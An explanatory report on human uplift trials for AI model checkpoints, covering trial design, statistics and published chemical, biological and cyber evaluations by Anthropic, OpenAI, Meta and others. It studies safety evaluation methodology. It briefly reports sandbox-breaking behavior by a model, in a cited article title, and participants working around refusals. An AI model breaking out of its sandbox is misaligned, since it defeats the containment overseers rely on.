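# Human uplift trials on pre-release AI model checkpoints

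## What is an uplift trial, and what is a pre-release checkpoint?

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much better people perform a task with an AI model than without it. The models are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the tasks range from programming to legal work. AI safety trials usually study misuse by testing whether a novice, or a small team with some training, could get further towards a biological or chemical weapon with the model's help. Developers want to know this before they release a model, but a trial takes weeks, and they often keep training the model during that time. Participants therefore tend to use a checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved at some point during its training, while the public later receives a different version with added protections.

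Uplift is the difference between people's performance on a task with a model and without it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the term a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

### The steps of a trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because it describes nearly every step of the largest published uplift trial in a physical biology laboratory. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and used models that were already on the market, with the safety classifiers switched off.

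The researchers advertised around Boston and recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so every misuse trial uses stand-ins, and the researchers have to decide which traits of the real threat the stand-ins should share. An ethics board approved the plan. The researchers also publicly registered their main outcome before the participants started work, which kept them from picking the most striking result afterwards. Every participant then took a four-hour course in using language models, including those who would not use one during the study. If only one group had taken the course, the researchers could not have separated its effect from that of the models.

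An independent statistician then used a computer program to randomly assign 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. Participants in a control arm do the same task without the model, usually with internet search only. Random assignment spreads talent and motivation roughly evenly across the two arms, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the model.

Uplift is measured against a control group, and trials differ in which tools that group may use. Hong and colleagues used firewalls to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, measures uplift against the tools of 2023. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that a baseline like this is getting harder to recreate because much of the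 ordinary internet now includes AI. Reflection AI, a developer whose models anyone can download, had no group without AI in the trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Half of the participants used the company's new model, Beam, and half used Kimi K3, a rival model that was already freely available. The result is therefore about what Beam adds to existing models, a narrower question than what it adds to a search engine.

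Then the participants get a task and a time limit. In the Boston study, they worked through five laboratory tasks in 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and each task had a measurable criterion for success. In most published misuse trials, participants only write a plan, and nobody carries it out. Anthropic allowed 16 hours for one such plan, and Reflection AI allowed five. Planning trials are quicker and safer, but they leave out manual skill and the many ways a sound plan can fail in the laboratory.

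Grading should be blind, meaning that the grader does not know which arm a piece of work came from. Participants cannot be blind, since they can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations of AI may affect how they work. In Boston, two couriers who knew the assignments collected the samples, mixed them across the arms and passed them on under code names. Experts grade written plans with a rubric, which lists what a workable plan must contain or the errors that would make it fail. Anthropic's rubric for a virology plan had 96 points and 18 "critical failures", any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

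Last, the researchers compare the arms. The main outcome in Boston was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model arm did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference to this outcome. On one of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without them, a gap just short of statistical significance.

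### Difference and ratio

The headline figure for the cell-growing result can be either a difference or a ratio. Subtracting one success rate from the other gives an uplift of 13.5 percentage points. Dividing one by the other gives a ratio of about 1.25, or a quarter more successes. The two figures give much the same impression here, but in other trials they may give different ones.

A hypothetical trial has two tasks and 100 people in each arm. On the easy task, 40 people succeed without the model and 60 with it. On the hard task, one person succeeds without it and four with it.

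| Invented task | Control arm | Model arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| Hard | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |

The model matters far more on the easy task when measured by the difference in success rates, but far more on the hard task when measured by their ratio. For the hard task, a developer who wanted to reassure the public could truthfully report three extra successes in a hundred attempts, and a critic could truthfully report that the model quadruples the success rate. Which figure is more useful depends on the purpose. The difference gives the number of additional successes (30 if a thousand people attempted the hard task), while the ratio gives the factor by which the existing danger grows. Readers need both figures or, better still, the two raw rates, from which they can calculate both.

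Ratios also become unstable when the lower score is close to zero, as it often is in misuse trials. In Reflection AI's trial, ten people using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6 points and ten using Beam averaged 0.4, a difference of 6.2 points and a ratio of more than 16. The median score in both groups was zero, but one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1, the difference to 0.7 and the ratio to less than 3. Reflection AI warned that the sample was too small for a firm ranking of the two models.

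Published results use both forms. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists ratios for some, such as 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, and differences in average scores for others. Putting these results on one scale requires the underlying scores.

Developers compare such results with thresholds in their own safety policies, and two of Anthropic's come up throughout this subject. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. In the wording of April 2026, a model reaches it if it can significantly help threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert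 backing to do the same with weapons whose potential damage goes far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026 to track the threat more closely. Neither April definition gives a number, so somebody has to judge what counts as "significantly", which could mean a large difference or a large ratio.

### From first training to product

A language model goes through several stages of training, and its developer can save a copy at any point. Reflection AI has described these stages in unusual detail for its model Beam. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned general patterns from 23.8 trillion tokens, the fragments of words and code that such models process. This took just under four weeks on 6,144 specialized chips. A middle stage increased the amount of text Beam could handle at once. Then came post-training, which shapes a model's skills,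 behavior and refusals.

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. Beam made over 100 million attempts in four weeks. Reflection AI trained two models from the pretrained one, one for skill at tasks and one for safe conduct, and then used both as teachers for a single model that combined their abilities.

Each copy of a model saved during training is a checkpoint, which Anthropic calls a "snapshot". A release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to deploy. Checkpoints of one model can share a name and still differ in ways that matter to a trial. Beam's scores rose with no sign of leveling off as Reflection AI put more computing power into reinforcement learning, so a checkpoint from halfway through would have been a weaker assistant than the finished model. Its willingness to help also changed.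 During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to its earlier level, and its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The merger with the other teacher then partly reversed both changes. A checkpoint from between these two steps would have been less willing to help than the released model. Reflection AI says only that its trial used "a pre-launch Beam checkpoint".

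A helpful-only model is a branch off this line that the developer has trained or altered so that it does not refuse harmful requests. Developers use these models in trials because a refusal would hide what the model can do, and because an attacker may find a way around the refusals after release. A helpful-only model made from a March checkpoint lacks any capabilities the main line gained in April. Removing refusals can also change more than the refusals themselves. McCaslin and colleagues point to tests in which the version with protections scored higher, perhaps because the extra training that removes refusals also damages some skills.

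Users interact with a product, and the model is only one part of it. The developer adds classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The product may also give the model tools such as web search. One model can therefore become two products. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes Anthropic's two releases of those names as the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top. Anthropic also found that safety instructions in its chat website's system prompt improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

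Safeguards are everything that limits misuse of a deployed model, including the refusals that developers train into the model and the classifiers, account checks and monitoring outside it. A statement about uplift has to specify whether safeguards were in place. For example, when Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, it said explicitly that it meant the model without safeguards.

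### Why the trial and the final model rarely meet

Uplift trials are harder to repeat than automated tests, so a developer can't simply run one on the finished product. An automated test needs only computers, and many attempts can run side by side. Reflection AI ran each of its automated biology tests three times on Beam and on 12 other models, and capped the longest attempts at two and a half hours. Its human trial covered two models and 20 people.

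Testing a new checkpoint requires a new group of participants, because people who have already done the task have learned from it. Researchers must recruit and pay them, give them days or weeks to work, and wait for experts to grade the results. In Boston, a participant with perfect attendance spent 156 hours in the laboratory. Most developers would not hold back a finished model for that long, so they start the trial early on whatever checkpoint exists, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

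After the trial, the developer continues training the model and adds safeguards before deploying it. The total gap between the trial and the deployed product can be written as the sum of these two changes.

*Deployed uplift − trial uplift = (uplift of the final model without safeguards − trial uplift) + (deployed uplift − uplift of the final model without safeguards)*

Here "trial uplift" means the uplift from the trial checkpoint without safeguards. The first bracket is the effect of further training, and the second is the effect of safeguards. The equation is true by arithmetic, because the uplift of the final model without safeguards is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This holds when uplift is measured as a difference. If it is measured as a ratio, the two changes multiply. If the control arm stays the same throughout, its score also cancels, leaving a comparison of how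 well people do with three versions of the model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a trial finds an uplift of 20 points. Further training would have raised this to 28, but safeguards then reduce it to 5. The trial overstated the uplift by 15 points for an ordinary user and understated it by 8 points for an attacker who gets past all the safeguards. With weaker safeguards, the two changes could have canceled out, and the trial figure would have matched the deployed one by accident. Neither the trial nor ordinary use of the product reveals the 28-point uplift, so a developer has to estimate it from something other than the original trial.

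An uplift trial measures a model's effect on particular people doing a particular task with particular tools at one time, and none of these conditions stays fixed after release. A real attacker may be more persistent than a paid volunteer, or may connect the model to software that the trial did not include. People also get better at using AI. In the model arm of the Boston trial, 40% of participants never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could have read one.

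## What trials have developers run before release, and what did they find?

Most of the published pre-release trials come from Anthropic. OpenAI had already run a larger trial on GPT-4. Like Anthropic's trials, it had written tasks, a control group with internet access, and experts who graded the answers against a rubric.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 people, the largest of its kind at the time. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly divided each half between a control arm with only the internet and a model arm with the internet and GPT-4. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack from the first idea to the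 release of a biological agent. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would come away with a complete recipe. Participants had up to five hours under supervision and typically finished in about three. An expert graded every answer blind on a scale from 1 to 10, and a second expert confirmed the scores.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. For completeness, which measured whether an answer included the necessary details, the gains were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Using GPT-4 did not save time. None of the score differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, which sets a stricter standard for each result because a study that tests many differences can find some by chance. If OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, the difference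 would have been significant.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift and that the result was inconclusive. It also argued that standard statistical methods are poorly suited to safety tests because they mainly guard against false alarms, while a missed danger can do far more harm.

GPT-4 had been public since March 2023, so the trial could not have informed its release. The students used a standard version already available to OpenAI's customers, while the experts used a research-only version that did not refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI presented the trial as a first attempt at a "tripwire" for future models.

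It is hard to explain why the experts gained more than the students, because the experts used a research-only version of the model and the students used the standard one. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, against about 1% of the experts', and students spent time trying to get around the refusals. The research-only version also wrote longer answers. In one example, it listed 18 items and the standard version listed 10. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their knowledge, from a model that refused less often, or from longer answers, which contain more of the details that earn points.

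Some participants who had access to GPT-4 never used it. OpenAI still included them in that group's results, so the trial measured the effect of having access, which is what people get when a model is released.

### Planning trials for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial from 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without the model, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic instead took the results as a sign that unwritten laboratory skills may hold novices back less than many people had suggested. It then agreed to co-sponsor a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

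For the Claude 4 models, which Anthropic released in May 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive written plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the model groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, each group had 8 to 10 people, whom Anthropic hired through the recruiting firms Sepal AI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

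People using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control arm, and people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Both groups also made substantially fewer critical failures. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with only the internet. Anthropic attributes the different result to progress in the models since then.

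Based on its evaluations, Anthropic decided that it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would uplift people with basic technical training. It released the model with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution. The evaluations had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, but under Anthropic's policy, being unable to rule out the risk was enough to justify the stricter protections.

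### Virology protocols, from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its next models a harder task and recruited more expert participants. It reported virology protocol trials for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Opus 4.5 system card lists the trial as a test for ASL-4, the level above the protections Anthropic had given Opus 4. The Opus 4.6 card also lists a separate uplift trial in what Anthropic calls creative biology.

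The participants were PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefense. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus, using published methods. Graders counted how many of the rubric's 18 critical failures each protocol contained.

The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people in the model arm and 11 in the control arm. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared four groups. Six people had only the internet, 10 had Opus 4.6, and 12 had a helpful-only version of an earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. In the fourth group, that same model worked alone as an agent with software tools and produced five protocols.

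| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Days in which to use the 16 hours | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| People with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| People with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group and made about a third fewer critical failures than people with Opus 4.6. However, every protocol they wrote still contained critical failures, and all but two had at least four, so the number of protocols that would have worked stayed at zero.

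Anthropic had decided it would regard the result as notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, but they averaged more than twice that. The average is a debatable measure, since an attacker needs only one good protocol. But the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best one written with Opus 4.6, so the newer model brought no improvement on that measure.

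Comparisons between the separate trials are less reliable. People with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the model was not the only difference between the trials. Anthropic warns that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the later groups had three. The participants were also different people, and in groups of ten, a few strong or weak biologists can noticeably change the average.

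Anthropic added the five runs without people to find out whether participants lacked the tools or skill to make full use of the model. The protocols the model wrote alone had three to five critical failures each and ranked between the median and the 83rd percentile of those that people wrote with its help. Trained biologists given 16 hours thus added little to what the model produced alone. On tasks like this one, a human trial may measure the model's own ability much more than how well people work with it.

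The participants were also much better trained than the people CB-1 describes, which could bias the result in either direction. A biologist with a doctorate can catch mistakes that a novice would copy into the plan, which makes the model look more useful. But the biologist also knows more to begin with, so the model has less to add.

### Scenario trials and red teaming

Alongside the virology trial, Anthropic ran a second study of Mythos Preview that it also called an uplift trial, although no participants worked without the model. Ten PhD-level biologists, again without weapons or defense expertise, had up to 16 hours to plan a catastrophic biological scenario with the model's help. Several outside experts graded each plan, judging directly how much the model had contributed and whether the plan could work.

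Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if the graders had found it substantially uplifted, credible, and clearly better than what earlier models had produced. No plan met all three criteria. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps, and in some cases the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. The graders judged the overall results similar to those of earlier models.

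The study resembles expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model and then rate it. More than a dozen experts did this with Mythos Preview, rating its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few people in the world could provide). The median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, the level of a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided in advance to take CB-2 capability seriously if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4.

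Experts could consistently build largely feasible scenarios with the model, while the ten biologists could not. Anthropic saw this as a sign that Mythos Preview multiplies the abilities people already have. The difference alone does not show this, because the experts would have beaten the biologists without any model. Anthropic accepted that experts can find credible routes to catastrophic harm on their own, so it relied more on their ratings of the model's help than on the quality of their plans. Those ratings require the experts to estimate what they would have managed without the model, which a control arm measures.

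### Mythos 5 and the question of replacing specialists

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold, which changed what a trial had to find out. A model now reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to novel chemical and biological weapons. A well-resourced team with such a model would no longer need to recruit one of the few world-leading specialists. Comparing model users with a control arm that has internet access can show that the model helps people, but not easily that it could replace a specialist.

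Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, describes a new version of the catastrophic-scenario trial with five teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, a person with operational expertise and a heavy user of language models, which is closer to how a real group might be organized than a biologist working alone. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but this is their own estimate, since no team worked without the model. All five chose the same broad class of biological agent, and experts found critical gaps in every plan.

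A chemistry trial did have a control arm. Seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. All ten worked independently on a task about novel chemical agents, and outside experts graded the results with the same uplift rubric as in the biology trial. Anthropic found significant uplift over the control arm, clustered at a moderate level. It gives no scores, so it is unclear whether "significant" refers to a statistical test or a large difference. With three people in the control arm, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the comparison considerably.

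The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. The research group Frontier Design paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

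Anthropic called this the strongest evidence for CB-2 capability from any single test, and suggested that access to Mythos 5 had canceled out the specialists' advantage. The exercise also had a practical advantage. Requests to protect crops do not trigger refusals, so participants could use the finished model instead of an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. But no pairs worked without the model, so the exercise could not measure how much of the specialists' advantage the model removed. There were also so few pairs that, if generalists and specialists were equally good, the generalists would do at least this well by chance one time in five.

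Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. As with Opus 4, it therefore added safeguards even though the evidence had not settled whether the model crossed the relevant threshold. Classifiers restrict advanced biology research in Fable 5, the version for general use, and only vetted users can access the fuller capabilities.

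The tests for Mythos 5 do not include the virology protocol trial. For known biological weapons, Anthropic relied on automated tests and expert red teaming. It was already treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities and applying the matching protections, so another trial on known weapons would have had little effect on the decision.

### Team exercises for the newest models

The human tests that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 have no control arm. According to the model's system card, Anthropic may omit labor-intensive methods such as uplift trials when a model does not advance the frontier, because they are unlikely to change the risk assessment. This is reasonable if a similar model has already had a thorough trial. Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable in this area than Mythos 5, but the only controlled trial of Mythos 5 had three chemists in its control arm. The last controlled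 trial in biology was the virology protocol trial of Mythos Preview, which had six people in its control arm.

Anthropic and Frontier Design repeated the plant-disease exercise on Mythos 5.1 with two specialist teams and three generalist teams. The specialists scored slightly higher this time, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Generalists had scored higher with Mythos 5, but a reversal is unsurprising with so few teams if the groups have similar abilities with the model. In both exercises, generalists with the model scored close to specialists who also had it.

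Red teaming of Mythos 5.1 also showed how much a result can depend on a single rater. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic also asked scientists and engineers in its fellowship program to try to design a novel or enhanced agent. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they found they needed their own expertise to ask the model useful questions.

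*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the conclusion depends too heavily on the subjective judgments of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten, and recommends that Anthropic recruit more.

Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5, which followed in September 2026, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across the chemical and biological tests, and Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also lists Frontier Design among the testers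 of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

The team exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), quotes Anthropic's findings from two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants with 16 hours for the task. A team of bacteriophage experts wrote the highest-rated report, but no report for this or any earlier model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data but poor at judging whether an idea was new.

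Without a control arm, Anthropic has to ask people how much the model contributed.

| Model | Who took part | Estimate of what the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 6 biologists, each with an AI expert | Graders: the work would take 72.5 working days without AI |
| Mythos 5.1 | 5 biologists, each with an AI expert | 7 of 9 participants: impossible without the model |
| Mythos 5.2 | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Graders: 15 working days without the model. Participants: impossible in 16 hours without it (13 of 16 and 14 of 16) |

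The figures in working days are estimates, and they depend heavily on the task. The graders' estimate rose from 8.4 working days for Opus 5.5 to 15 for Mythos 5.2, which suggests progress, but it was 72.5 for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic's other tests do not show its models becoming so much less helpful, so probably either the plant-disease task was longer or its graders had a different idea of how fast people work. The participants' answers are also guesses, because they had not tried the task without the model.

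Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2 but asks what result would have put it above. Readers could check the virology trial's result against a numerical standard, an average of 1.8 critical failures. Mowshowitz found no such standard for the new exercise and doubts that its method would reveal a sudden jump in capability before release.

### Other developers, and cyberattacks

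In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an index comparing seven developers. It listed one human uplift trial, Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4, and entered "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. The index omits earlier studies by two of these developers. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study 18 months earlier, and Meta had reported two uplift studies in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper released with its largest Llama 3 model. An index of the models current in mid-2025 could fairly leave these studies out, since they concerned older models.

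In one study, Meta asked 62 of its staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, to attempt a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet. They then attempted a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3. Using each person as their own control reduces the number of participants needed, but practice in the first round may improve performance in the second. Meta found no significant uplift for novices or experts. In its other study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictional plan for a chemical or biological attack, with either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3. Meta again found no significant uplift.

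Reflection AI's 2026 trial of Beam is a more recent case from outside Anthropic, though it had no group without AI.

Anthropic's published cyberattack results for its newest models come mainly from automated tests. In one of them, Help Net Security reports, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Such tests are easier to automate for software than for biology, because a computer can often check whether an attack on a program has worked, while checking a biological protocol takes an expert reader or a laboratory. A high score shows that the model can find vulnerabilities, but not how much further a person with little experience would get with its help, which Meta tried to measure with its volunteers.

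## How much can a model change during and after a trial?

Further training is the first of the two gaps between a trial and the deployed product, and its effect on uplift is hard to measure. Developers rarely publish results from the same test for two checkpoints of one model, and none of the trials described so far gave two checkpoints to human participants. Most of the evidence therefore comes from automated tests.

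### What can happen after the checkpoint

More reinforcement learning usually makes a model more skilled, as it did with Reflection AI's Beam. Safety training mainly changes what a model is willing to do, but it can also reduce skill, at least temporarily. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes this for o1-preview, an early version of the company's first model to reason at length before answering. Shortly before release, the version with safety training did worse at hacking challenges than a research version without it, but it had roughly caught up by release. Merging checkpoints can change both skill and willingness, in either direction.

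A model can also become more useful without any training, because its usefulness depends partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 made code run 427 times faster on one task with an experimental scaffold, more than twice the speedup it achieved with the standard one. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a cyberattack test rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100% when a team at Google connected it to debugging tools several months after its launch. But when the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software, it saw no clear effect on a test about planning genetic experiments.

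Longer reasoning can also raise scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caps models at 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest of these tasks every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks and expects a higher cap would raise scores further.

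A model may also reason less in the released product than it did in the trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes a slider that lets paying ChatGPT users choose how much effort the model puts into an answer. OpenAI tests dangerous capabilities at the maximum setting to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. A human trial at that setting would overstate how much the model helps most users, but a trial at a low setting could underestimate its help to an attacker willing to wait longer for answers.

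### Measured differences between checkpoints

The clearest published comparisons of earlier and later versions of a model are for o1-preview, released in September 2024, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The later version is the final model in the o1-preview comparison, while in the Mythos Preview comparison it is a newer checkpoint that AISI received after its first round of tests.

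| Model and test | Earlier checkpoint | Later version | Could the gap be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, high-school hacking challenges | 26.7% | 43.0% | Unclear without the number of challenges |
| o1-preview, professional hacking challenges | 2.5% | 7.3% | Possibly, since few were solved |
| o1-preview, errors in laboratory protocols | 74.5% | 81% | Depends on the number of questions |
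| Mythos Preview, "The Last Ones" (simulated attack) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Easily |
| Mythos Preview, "Cooling Tower" (simulated attack) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Yes, taken alone |

Most of the scores OpenAI published for o1-preview came from a near-final model that was still in training. OpenAI described the final model's gains as slight in one part of its report, but called the gain on hacking challenges "nontrivial" in another. OpenAI used more than a hundred challenges across three levels of difficulty but did not say how many were at each level, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the gains were due to chance. The improvement did not affect the release decision, because OpenAI still rated the model's cybersecurity risk as low.

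The change mattered more in biology. OpenAI argued, citing multiple-choice tests, that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon because they would lack hands-on laboratory skills. In October 2024, the blog Planned Obsolescence objected that the results did not clearly support that conclusion. On the test about laboratory protocols, experts with access to Google had scored about 79%. The near-final model scored below that level and the final model slightly above it, so anyone who looked only at OpenAI's chart would have wrongly concluded that the released model did worse than the experts. The 6.5-point gap could easily be due to chance on a test with 100 questions, but hardly on one with 1,000. OpenAI did not give the final model's scores on the other two tests that the blog examined.

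The same problem arose again in December 2024 with the full o1 model. OpenAI reported results for both a near-final checkpoint and the released model. It described the changes between them as better formatting and instruction following, and judged that its earlier tests of dangerous capabilities still applied. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) that OpenAI had largely not tested the model it released. Better instruction following could make a model noticeably more helpful to someone working through a long plan, even though the changes sound minor.

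OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), published the following month, was more precise about which checkpoints were tested. Two persuasion studies with human participants and the red teaming used a near-final checkpoint, while all other tests used the final model. OpenAI judged that the human results remained valid because later training had brought only small improvements. Similarly, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside testers checked the model's refusals on an early snapshot, but xAI's published results are for the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated.

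Mythos Preview is the best recent evidence that a model can change substantially under one name. AISI tests models on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The newer checkpoint doubled the number of successes and became the first model to complete the second simulation, "Cooling Tower".

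Ten attempts are too few to trust either result alone. If the two checkpoints were equally good at "The Last Ones", nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six to three more than a third of the time. A single attempt can also change a result noticeably. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI had seen GPT-5.5 complete the same simulation twice in ten attempts, while AISI's later figure was three. But the newer Mythos checkpoint did better on both simulations, and if the two checkpoints were equally good, a combined gain of this size would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

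The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was also weaker in other tests. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests into a single index. On this index, the version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend in earlier models (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, which was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The gap between the two checkpoints was therefore equivalent to roughly four months of progress, though this estimate is imprecise, partly because they did not take all the same tests. Epoch AI thinks the shared name explains some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview, because people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for the weaker checkpoint.

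The biologists in Anthropic's virology trial also used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but the gain in hacking does not show how much better they would have done with the April version, because skills in different fields can develop separately. When Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6, some did better in biology and others in hacking or in working autonomously. It therefore reported the highest score from any checkpoint on each automated biology test. This is cautious, but a single checkpoint may not have achieved all of these scores, and picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to exaggerate ability. A human trial usually covers only one checkpoint of a new model, so it cannot combine results in this way. If that checkpoint is relatively weak in biology, the trial will understate the uplift from the final model.

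Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained by June 2026. Its red teaming, uplift trials and automated tests on known biological weapons all used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare the two directly.

### When a lower score reflects a change of style

Scores can also fall between versions without a loss of ability. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of Anthropic's long virology tasks, below Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). Anthropic attributed this to a change of style, since Mythos 5 usually wrote shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often left out small steps that the rubric rewards. Anthropic did not consider the difference a real loss of ability or important to the risk from known weapons.

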